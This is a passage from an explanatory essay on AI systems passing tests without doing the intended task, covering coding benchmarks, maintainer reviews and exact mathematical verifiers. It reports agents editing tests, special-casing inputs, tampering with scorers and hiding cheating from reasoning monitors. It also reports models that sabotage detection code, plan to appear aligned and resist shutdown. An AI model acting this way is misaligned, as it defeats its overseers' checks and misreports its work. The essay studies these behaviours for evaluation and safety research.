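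This formula doesn't depend on how the attempt succeeded. Suppose λ is 0.1 per dollar. A careful solution that costs $3 and passes 80% of the time earns 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 on average. A shortcut that costs $1 and passes 70% of the time earns 0.6, so training favours the shortcut even if no user would want it. Stricter tests can reverse this, for example by cutting the shortcut's pass rate to 50%, which lowers its average to 0.4.

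Test quality therefore matters even more when training penalises effort. Cognition tripled the number of training environments for SWE-2 and repeatedly used earlier versions of the model to harden the tests.

### How SWE-bench scores a patch

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is the best-known benchmark for coding agents. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers report faults as *issues* and propose changes as *pull requests*. Each project's *maintainers* review pull requests and decide whether to merge them into the code. Every SWE-bench problem pairs an issue with the pull request that resolved it.

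The model receives the text of the issue and the code as it stood before the human fix. The evaluator applies the model's patch and runs two sets of tests that the model does not see. The patch must pass both. The first set fails on the original code and should pass once the patch resolves the issue. The second set passes both before and after the human fix, and checks that the patch has not broken anything else.

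Some of the early SWE-bench problems were unfair or impossible. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them, with three engineers assigned to each problem, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Epoch AI, a research group, says this smaller set mainly tests whether models can fix simple bugs in a few well-known projects.

### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark it had helped to create. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models' limitations explained the remaining failures. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes an audit of the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

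They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the issue did not mention. One task was to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and the tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. For example, one pull request had resolved three issues and its tests covered all three, but the model was given the description of only one.

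These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%, so the leading models were already close to the highest score they could fairly get.

The other reason was *contamination*, meaning that the models had seen some of the problems and their solutions in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to prompt three models from different companies about each problem and test what they had memorised. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

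People use the benchmark to predict how a model will do on bugs it has never seen. A model that remembers a fix does repair that bug, but its pass is almost no evidence of how it will do on unseen ones.

Contamination can also help a model pass faulty tests. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the issue did not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning showed that it knew the parameter from the project's later release notes. A model that has memorised a project's history can therefore pass a test that a good programmer who has never seen that history would fail.

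OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An audit assisted by AI agents judged 200 of the tasks broken, and human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. If that is right, the best model must have passed broken tasks that make up at least a tenth of the benchmark.

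Some of those passes were probably undeserved, because some tests in SWE-bench Pro checked too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution could pass. Human reviewers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the AI-assisted audit found it in 4.1%. Many other tests were too strict, as before. OpenAI attributes much of the problem to the tests' origin in pull requests, where developers write tests to check their own change and have no reason to make them fair to every other solution.

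### What maintainers would accept

A maintainer's decision whether to accept code is a better measure of its robustness than a test result, because maintainers have to deal with any problems the code causes later. METR has compared the two measures twice.

In August 2025, METR had an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The tasks were big, with the human versions changing more than 500 lines on average. The agent's changes passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff then reviewed passing changes and found none ready to merge. Typical faults were missing tests, poor formatting and low code quality.

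METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports a larger comparison on SWE-bench Verified, where the average human fix is about 17 lines. Four active maintainers, from three of the benchmark's 12 projects, reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing who or what had written each patch.

Maintainers can be inconsistent when they review patches, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided every acceptance rate by 0.68, which turns a rate of 34%, for example, into 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points below the SWE-bench score. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests.

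The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI patches as often as good human ones. Without the adjustment, the gap is 35 points. The adjusted and unadjusted gaps are both too large to attribute to chance.

Some of the rejected patches did not fix the issue or broke other code, and those are unintended passes by any standard. Others worked but were verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Whether these should count as failures depends on whether the goal is a working program or a maintainable codebase. Newer models had shifted towards the milder faults. Claude 4.5 Sonnet improved on Claude 4 Opus mostly in code quality.

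METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the style problems. The newest model in the comparison dates from 2025, and the evidence that the gap was growing is weak.

The maintainers also reviewed patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid patch wrongly rejected for only one of them. OpenAI had audited problems that a strong model kept failing, which are more likely to have unfair tests. That would explain why its audit seems to conflict with the maintainers' finding.

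### Grading for a merge

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark in which Cognition tried to build maintainers' judgement into the test. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Some criteria are *blockers*, which a change must satisfy before the maintainer would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is a weighted sum of the criteria it meets.

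Ordinary tests check behaviour, and several other methods check the rest:

- The evaluator runs the agent's own tests on the original, broken code, where they should fail. A test that passes there has not detected the bug.
- Limits on which files and how many lines may change catch patches that wander outside the task.
- A language model adapts the tests to the agent's choice of names, so that a correct solution with a different function name can still pass.
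- Another language model reviews the style of the code against written criteria.

None of these checks is reliable on its own. A test that always fails would satisfy the first check, and a language model acting as judge can make mistakes that an agent might learn to exploit. Before release, each author therefore tried to pass with a wrong solution, as a lazy or hostile programmer might, and then tried to write a valid solution that the criteria would reject. Cognition's agent also looked for loopholes. Lu and colleagues report a false-pass rate 81% lower than SWE-bench Pro's.

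One task shows what the stricter grading adds. The agent had to write a function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in a program. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and sent the others straight to the error output. The result on the screen is the same for now, but if someone later changes where the function sends warnings, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. No test of the program's current output could catch this flaw, which the maintainer had made a blocker. The rule is strict for a patch that works, but it does measure something like robustness to future edits.

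Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) draws on 55% more projects and has 43% more blockers. It puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning that the agent meets requirements a good programmer would infer without being told. For example, if a prompt describes a bug in one part of the code and the same bug exists in a related part, the agent should fix both.

| Model | Score on version 1.1 | Score on version 2.0 | Points lost |
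|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). A change that clears every blocker can still lose marks for style, so the share of changes that clear them all is at least 49.1% and probably higher. The score therefore does not mean that maintainers would reject the other 50.9%.

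The table also gives a rough check on whether training against tests taught SWE-2 anything general. SWE-2 led Kimi K3, the model it started from, by 5.8 points on the older version and 6.2 on the newer one, which came out after SWE-2 did. So the gain was not limited to the older version. But SWE-2 also fell from third place to sixth, which suggests that its rank on the older version overstated its ability relative to other models. Cognition makes both the model and the benchmark, so an outside test would be more convincing.

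### Deliberate gaming

The failures so far could all come from honest attempts that fell short. Researchers have also caught agents attacking the evaluator.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR described agents that tampered with the scoring code or obtained the stored answers instead of doing the work. OpenAI's o3 did this in about 30% of runs on RE-Bench, a small set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on a much larger set of general software tasks. METR thinks the most likely explanation is that agents could see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench but usually couldn't on the other tasks. A single reward hacking rate for a model is therefore hard to interpret without a description of what the model could see.

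It is often hard to tell whether a solution is a cheat or just a poor attempt. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) removes this difficulty by altering tests so that they contradict the written task. Its problems come from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming exercises. For example, if a task asked for a program that adds two numbers, an altered test might require 2 + 2 to equal 5. No solution can do what the task says and also pass, so the honest score is zero and every pass violates the task.

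GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench problems in which one expected answer had been changed, and 54% of those in which two tests contradicted each other. Some agents edited the tests, and others wrote code that checked for the test cases and handled them differently from other inputs.

These rates measure how often GPT-5 cheats when the tests conflict with the task, so they are not estimates for ordinary work, where an honest solution usually exists. Such conflicts can also arise in practice, since OpenAI's audits found mistakes in real test suites. An agent that writes code to pass an incorrect test also hides the mistake from the people who could correct it.

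Zhong and colleagues then changed the prompt to tell the model to stop and report a faulty test instead of forcing a pass. GPT-5's cheating rate on one version of the short exercises fell from roughly 90% to about 1%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but it made the agents worse at the original, solvable problems because they could no longer use the tests to find their own errors. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them was a compromise that stops tampering, though an agent can still write code for the particular cases it has read.

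*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways to detect gaming on problems that do have an honest solution: held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and a language model that reads the solution. Agents worked on LiveCodeBench problems in an environment that made cheating easy, and the study also included a manual review of solutions. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code both cheated explicitly on some problems. The language model classified clear cases well, and adding the held-out tests improved detection only a little.

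That last result is consistent with the program repairs, where held-out tests exposed many bad patches, because a held-out test detects wrong output, whatever the cause. It can't distinguish cheating from an ordinary bug, and it misses an agent that tries to cheat but also solves the problem.

### Agents that can state the task

Ofria could not explain the purpose of the test to the digital organisms, but a language model has read the instructions and can usually say what they mean. When METR asked o3, after it had cheated, whether its behaviour matched what the user intended, it answered no ten times out of ten.

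This does not show that the model weighed up the user's wishes and chose to ignore them, because training can strengthen a way of passing tests without changing the model's ability to describe the task. The practical consequences are still large, because instructions don't always prevent cheating. They sometimes work, as in *ImpossibleBench*, but o3 went on exploiting one of METR's tasks in most runs after METR told it not to cheat.

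Designers can also check the model's written reasoning for test exploits. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI used one language model to monitor another during reinforcement learning on coding tasks. A monitor that read the reasoning caught 95% of instances of two widespread exploits, compared with 60% for one that saw only the actions. The agents' reasoning often included explicit plans to get around the tests.

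Baker and colleagues also tried penalising such reasoning during training. When the penalty was strong enough, the agent kept cheating but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. The monitor was now part of the test, and the agent had learned to pass it too. Baker and colleagues recommend putting no training pressure on the reasoning, so that it stays useful as a held-out check.

### From exploiting tests to other misbehaviour

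*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports evidence that when a model learns to exploit its tests, the damage can spread beyond bad code.

Researchers started with a model that had not been through the usual training to be a helpful assistant, and gave it documents describing ways to exploit coding tests. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding environments from Anthropic's training, chosen because those exploits worked in them. The model learned to use the exploits, and at about the same point in training, its behaviour got worse on tests unrelated to passing coding tasks.

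In one of these tests, the researchers asked the model to work on code for detecting reward hacking, and in 12% of attempts it tried to sabotage the work. In another, they simply asked about its goals. In half of its responses, its private reasoning included a plan to appear well behaved while concealing other aims, although nobody had trained it to do this or to sabotage work.

After ordinary training from human feedback, the model behaved well in conversations like those used in that training, so it would have passed a test made of conversations. But it still misbehaved when working as an agent.

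The wording of the training prompt changed how far the misbehaviour spread. When the prompt included a statement that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting, the model still exploited them more than 99% of the time, but its misbehaviour elsewhere fell by 75% to 90%. MacDiarmid and colleagues favour the explanation that models learn from pretraining to associate cheating with other kinds of bad conduct. On this account, cheating against instructions trains a model to be an untrustworthy assistant, whereas cheating with permission does not, because the model is following its instructions.

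Both models exploited the same environments and earned nearly the same reward, yet they behaved very differently elsewhere. A sentence in the prompt accounted for much of the difference. As with the eight functions that passed the three-bit test, the score did not determine which kind of model came out of training.

An earlier experiment by another group had a similar result. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), Taylor, Chua and colleagues trained models on about a thousand examples of harmless gaming, such as stuffing a poem with the words a grader was looking for. In unrelated conversations, GPT-4.1 then gave some harmful advice and tried to avoid being shut down. The models were trained on written examples rather than through reinforcement learning, so the result supports the general idea but doesn't replicate Anthropic's study.

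MacDiarmid and colleagues taught their model the exploits in advance and picked environments where those exploits would succeed. Their experiment therefore shows that the spread can happen, but it is weak evidence of how often it happens when a company is trying to prevent it. Giving the model permission to cheat limits the damage from exploits that slip through, but the model still learns them and still doesn't do the coding tasks.

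### How often agents do the job

Reports of gaming are as selective as the anecdotes from digital evolution. On its general software tasks, METR detected cheating in fewer than 1% of o3's runs. Maintainers would have merged about half of the passing patches on SWE-bench Verified and rejected the rest, and the models that wrote those patches are now more than a year old.

Agents can also beat the researchers' code they are measured against. *AI Agents Beat Published Researchers' Code in 28 of 48 Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports on FrontierCS 2, a benchmark from the University of California, Berkeley. Its makers took 48 computer science papers, deleted the code for each paper's main contribution, and gave agents five hours without internet access to write something better. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the original code on 28 papers and GPT-6 Astra on 22. The papers' code was public, so a model might remember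 some of it, but reproducing the original would not be enough to beat it. However, the comparison uses the papers' own workloads, so a winning program could have been tuned to them.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, warned of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported. The concern is that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

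The experiments support the second half of that argument better than the first. Models do learn to game grading, and can do it knowingly. For this to lead to a takeover, the habit would have to spread to more dangerous conduct and survive attempts to remove it. Anthropic's study is evidence that it can spread, but one line in the prompt prevented most of the spread. In *ImpossibleBench*, an instruction nearly eliminated the cheating itself. A sceptic can fairly reply that a problem simple measures reduce this much does not look like the beginning of a catastrophe.

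Christiano's side can reply that the researchers in each of those experiments knew which exploits to look for, because they had planted them or had made the tests impossible to pass honestly. OpenAI took about a year and a half to discover how many of the tests in its hand-checked benchmark were faulty, and a company that trains a model on many thousands of environments can't inspect each one that closely. Baker and colleagues also found that a model under pressure not to reveal its cheating may stop revealing it.

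## Mathematics checked by exact verifiers

A mathematical problem can be so precise that a test measures exactly what is wanted. For example, one problem is to fit 26 circles into a unit square without overlaps and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. An evaluator that checks exactly that the circles fit without overlapping and adds up their radii covers the whole problem. Similarly, a proof is valid if every step follows the rules of logic, and new inputs or a change in temperature cannot make it fail later.

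Unintended passes can still happen if the evaluator only approximates the condition, or if the condition as written is not what the mathematicians meant.

### AlphaEvolve on 67 problems

In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model rewrites programs. Most of the problems involve finding an object that maximises or minimises some quantity. AlphaEvolve matched the best known result in most cases, improved on it in several and fell short in others.

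| Problem | Earlier record | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| Unit spheres touching a central one in 11 dimensions (higher is better) | 592 | 593 |
| First autocorrelation constant (lower is better) | 1.50992 | 1.5032 |
| Second autocorrelation constant (higher is better) | 0.901564 | 0.961 |
| Difference bases (lower is better) | 2.6571 | 2.6390 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380924 |

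Some of these records needed expert help. AlphaEvolve could not improve on the old value for difference bases until the researchers showed it code for a known construction. The researchers conclude that AlphaEvolve is good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had taken the time to try, but is probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

In most runs, AlphaEvolve evolved programs that search for an object instead of programs that build one directly. Each program had a fixed amount of time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best object found so far. These programs are often hard to interpret, but that does not affect the result, because the evaluator checks only the object they find.

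### One problem in detail

The first autocorrelation problem concerns the sum of two numbers drawn independently from the same probability distribution on the interval from −1/4 to 1/4. The sum lies between −1/2 and 1/2, an interval of length 1, so its probability density must reach at least 1 somewhere. The problem asks for the largest number C, which is greater than 1, such that the density has a peak of at least C for every choice of the original distribution.

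Any distribution that someone writes down proves an upper limit on C, since C cannot exceed that distribution's peak. The search uses bar charts with n equally wide bars of heights a₁ to aₙ. The density of the sum then consists of straight segments, so its peak is at one of the points where they join, and the limit on C is

2n × (the largest value of Σ aᵢaⱼ over pairs with i + j = k, for any k) / (Σ aᵢ)²

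Small cases can be worked out by hand:

| Heights | Sums of products | Limit on C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 × 1/1 = 2 |
| 2, 1 | 4, 4, 1 | 4 × 4/9 ≈ 1.778 |
| 8, 4, 3 | 64, 64, 64, 24, 9 | 6 × 64/225 ≈ 1.707 |

The heights in the table make the first n sums equal. Extending this pattern to more bars lowers the limit towards π/2 (about 1.571), which mathematicians once conjectured to be the true value of C. Numerical searches disproved this, and ten bars are enough to do so. After the researchers told AlphaEvolve about a method from the earlier literature, it found a bar chart that lowered the limit to 1.5032. *ThetaEvolve* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2025) then used a much smaller language model to lower it slightly, from 1.503164 to 1.503133.

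If the heights are whole numbers, the calculation involves no rounding, so each limit is a theorem. But the search could not find C itself. The best proven lower limit is 1.28, and raising it requires a proof that covers every possible distribution, not a single example. The best charts are highly irregular, and nobody has reported a principle behind them.

### Loopholes in approximate evaluators

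Georgiev and colleagues first tried a related problem, about how much a function overlaps with shifted copies of itself. They let AlphaEvolve propose any function and estimated the integrals numerically from sample points. Every attempt eventually produced a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. The researchers say that if they tried again, they would allow only functions shaped like bar charts, with limited height and bars of fixed width. A finite sum then gives the exact integral, so a candidate can't raise its score by exploiting gaps between sample points.

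They found similar loopholes where an evaluator checked a condition such as positivity at only a finite number of points. For example, the function cos(200πx) would pass a positivity check at multiples of 0.01, where it equals 1, but it falls to −1 halfway between them.

Rounding is a milder problem. In the search for 593 spheres, the evaluator added up a penalty for every overlap, so a correct arrangement should score zero. Because computers store coordinates with limited precision, the best total was often slightly above zero. Georgiev and colleagues accepted totals below about 10⁻²⁰, because simple mathematical results could then turn the near-solution into an exact one.

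One such argument needs only whole numbers. A computer scales up the 593 directions, rounds their coordinates to integers, and calculates the squared distance from each point to the origin and to every other point. If the shortest distance between two points is at least as long as the longest distance to the origin, then in any triangle formed by the origin and two of the points, the side joining the two points is at least as long as the other two. The angle at the origin is therefore at least 60 degrees, which is exactly the condition for two unit spheres touching a central one not to overlap. The computer can check all 175,528 pairs in integer arithmetic, with no rounding error.

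Wang and colleagues made a similar correction for the 26 circles. Their evaluator allowed overlaps of up to 0.000001, which made the problem slightly easier. Shrinking every radius by that amount removes any overlap and lowers the sum of the radii by 0.000026. Their best packing still scores 2.635957 after the correction, compared with AlphaEvolve's 2.635863.

### Solutions for one n and for every n

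An exact check of one case does not prove anything about the next. In *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search*, Bhan, Raghuraman and colleagues (2026) looked for grids of 0s and 1s with as many 1s as possible, but with no three rows and three columns that have 1s at all nine crossings. For a grid of 11 rows and 21 columns, the evaluator can check all 219,450 combinations of three rows and three columns. The search found a valid grid with 116 ones. Other mathematicians had already proved that more was impossible, so 116 is the maximum. The search settled two other such maximums in the same way for less than $30 each.

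Two of the seven best programs do little more than print a finished grid, which is a complete answer only for a grid of that size. They resemble the robot's fixed list of moves in Mitchell's example.

Georgiev and colleagues tried to get more general programs by scoring each one on many values of n and averaging the results. One problem was to slide n thin triangles along a line so that together they cover as little area as possible. For a fixed n, AlphaEvolve beat a construction by the mathematician Uri Keich within five to ten steps, but when it had to write one program for every n, its programs did worse than Keich's construction as n grew. Given Keich's method as a hint, it produced a version that also worked when n was not a power of two, but the area jumped just after each power of two until the researchers asked it to fix this.

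It did better on Kakeya sets. Take the p³ points whose three coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to p − 1, with arithmetic that wraps around at the prime p. A Kakeya set contains a complete line in every direction, and the goal is to make it small. AlphaEvolve found a rule that, for every prime one more than a multiple of four, gives a set of at most

p³/4 + 7p²/8 − 1/8

points. That is 53 of the 125 points when p is 5, and 697 of 2,197 when p is 13. The first two terms match the previous record, so the improvement is only in the smaller terms.

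Scoring the rule on many primes could not prove that it works for all of them. Deep Think, another Google system, wrote a proof, and a third system, AlphaProof, turned it into a form that a computer could check. The proof for four dimensions involved elliptic curves and was too hard for AlphaProof, so the researchers checked it by hand.

Showing AlphaEvolve less data also helped it generalise. When it saw the best earlier solutions only for small n, it was more likely to find a rule that held for larger n.

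### What a proof checker guarantees

In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one checked exhaustively, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. This takes so many steps that people use software to do it. Lean is a programming language for writing such proofs, and Mathlib is its shared library of definitions and theorems. A small program called the kernel checks every step.

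If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the theorem follows from the axioms and the definitions in the file. A theorem can cover infinitely many cases, whereas a finite set of test inputs can establish the same result only if a separate proof shows that those inputs are enough, as the zero-one principle does for sorting networks. But the kernel cannot check that the formal statement means what its author intended.

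The Riemann hypothesis illustrates how a formal statement can go wrong. It concerns the zeta function, which takes a complex number and returns another. The function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have real part 1/2. A formal statement that failed to exclude −2 would be false, and people would discover the mistake when they couldn't prove it. A statement that covered only numbers with real part above 1 would be far more dangerous. The function has no zeros there, so the statement would be true and easy to prove.

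An optimiser that has to prove a statement benefits from any mistake in the statement that makes it easier to prove. People therefore have to read the statement, but they do not need to read the proof.

In some documented cases, formal code did not encode the intended problem. Wang and colleagues report that typing errors in AlphaEvolve's evaluator for the third autocorrelation problem had changed the problem AlphaEvolve was solving. They corrected the errors, so their results are not comparable with AlphaEvolve's.

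A paper and its code can also fail to match. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) notes that three papers without such code have since been retracted because of a sign error. But having Lean code does not guarantee that a paper's main theorem has been checked. A passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on the social network Mastodon estimates that for about 38 of 290 results, or roughly one in eight, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results, but readers could have taken "checked in Lean" to mean that it did.

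The kernel can also have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike in discoveries of such bugs in 2026, when AI models became good at finding them in Lean's kernel and in other proof checkers. Some people worried that an AI system might exploit a bug instead of proving a theorem, as coding agents have done with their evaluators. Breitner had not seen any agent try this unless told to. Lean users now run important proofs through several independently written checkers, since a bug in one is unlikely to be in the others. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

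### The proofs of 2026

These precautions soon mattered. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove for 167 years. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Williams (2026) estimates that this is probably more Lean than people have ever written.

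A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct, after four checks:

1. The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had gone over it carefully.
2. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors and obtained the same exported proof.
3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem in Alpöge's code was exactly the one in Mathlib.
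4. Several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the exported proof. The export contains only the proof, so malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

The first and third checks deal with a misstated theorem, and the fourth with a faulty or compromised evaluator. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because a proof with an extra axiom could assume its conclusion.

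Alpöge's release also proves related results about a wider family of functions, using its own statements rather than Mathlib's. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* goes through them clause by clause. Two of the statements need a strict inequality to exclude genuine zeros that lie elsewhere, so changing "greater than" to "at least" would make them false.

That September, an Anthropic model formalised a complete proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, following a human argument from the 1990s, according to Xena's *FLT* (2026). The same month, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution.

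Also in November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a deterministic linear-time algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links of least total length that connects all the points of a network. "Linear time" means that the number of steps grows only in proportion to the size of the network. This claim covers every possible network, so it needs a proof, and timing the algorithm on examples would not be enough. The problem had been open for decades. Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's 6.2 Astra model. The three researchers were able to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

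### What people learn from a solved problem

Nobody has yet done the same for the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge tried to produce a readable version of the proof, but it ran to more than 250,000 pages. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) quotes him calling it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true, but they don't understand why.

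Two months earlier, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had warned of this in a declaration, which Tao (2026) published on September 11 in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can solve major open problems, but called solving them "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding, and argued that AI companies harm mathematics by treating famous problems as a benchmark.

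Here, the solved problem is the test and understanding is the target. According to the declaration, the test used to work because solving a famous problem was a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until they could go into a textbook. A proof that nobody can read passes the same test without starting that process. The signatories also complain that companies rush to announce results before anyone has isolated the new methods or credited earlier work. Two days before the declaration, the blog Computational Complexity (2026) had described the same habit among researchers, who were using Lean to claim a theorem before writing it up so that others could follow it.

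More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but it also drew criticism. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, agreed with much of it, including the point that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11 and failing, but discovering a pattern in the differences between successive powers that made later lessons easier. Gowers objects to making understanding the main aim for everyone. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and value understanding as a means to that, and Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both kinds.

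*Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026) contains two other replies. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, accepts that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. On this view, a verified machine proof is one more tool to build on. M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees with the signatories about understanding but asks why they blame AI companies for maximising output when universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish.

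Nguyen is right that people can use a theorem without understanding its proof. Anyone whose work assumed the Riemann hypothesis can now drop the assumption. But the classification of finite simple groups is a weaker precedent than it seems, because people wrote that proof and different specialists understood its parts. The experts who certified the Riemann proof checked the statement and the software, but not the ideas in the proof.

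The signatories' worry applies to some machine results more than others. One of AlphaEvolve's constructions, for a problem related to the Kakeya problem, used complicated surfaces that Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand and found a better construction than any known before. One of them, Tao, who also signed the declaration, wrote a separate paper about it. People could also take up the machine's ideas in the spanning-tree algorithm. How much people learn seems to depend on whether the solution is short enough to study and whether someone studies it, neither of which can be determined from the verifier's verdict.

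In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large effort to formalise mathematics in Lean but warn that doing it as fast as possible would probably cause lasting damage.

### Verifiable and open-ended tasks

*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. One explanation is that a system can attempt a proof a million times and an exact verifier will reject every failure with little computation, so more computing power leads to more theorems. No program can judge whether an explanation is good or a new question is fruitful with the same certainty, and an optimiser that trains against an approximate judge may learn to exploit it, as the language models trained on learned reward models did.

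The two halves of Alpöge's project, the proof and the readable version, fit this pattern, since only the proof had an exact verifier. But one project is weak evidence, and the gap may narrow if people find better tests for explanations. Length would be a poor test, because the shortest proof of a theorem is often not the easiest to follow.

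## Networks with the same outputs and different insides

A test of outputs cannot show how a solution works, so researchers have to examine the solution itself, as Thompson and Layzell did with the evolved tone discriminator. Neural networks are easier to examine because a computer can read every weight (the strength of a connection) and record every signal. Researchers have used small networks to find out what kind of solution training produces.

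### Late success in modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to fill in tables for operations like this. They gave the networks each number as an unrelated symbol, with no information about order or size. They trained the networks on part of each table and tested them on the rest.

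A network trained on division modulo 97 got almost all of its training cases right within 1,000 steps. Its held-out accuracy barely improved until about 100,000 steps, and took close to a million to become nearly perfect. Power and colleagues call this delayed generalisation *grokking*. Anyone who stopped the run at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network had only memorised its training cases.

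### Adding by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out what a network of this kind computes once it generalises. Their main example was a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 from 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The transformer places the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles.

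A 12-hour clock shows the method on a smaller scale. To add 8 and 6:

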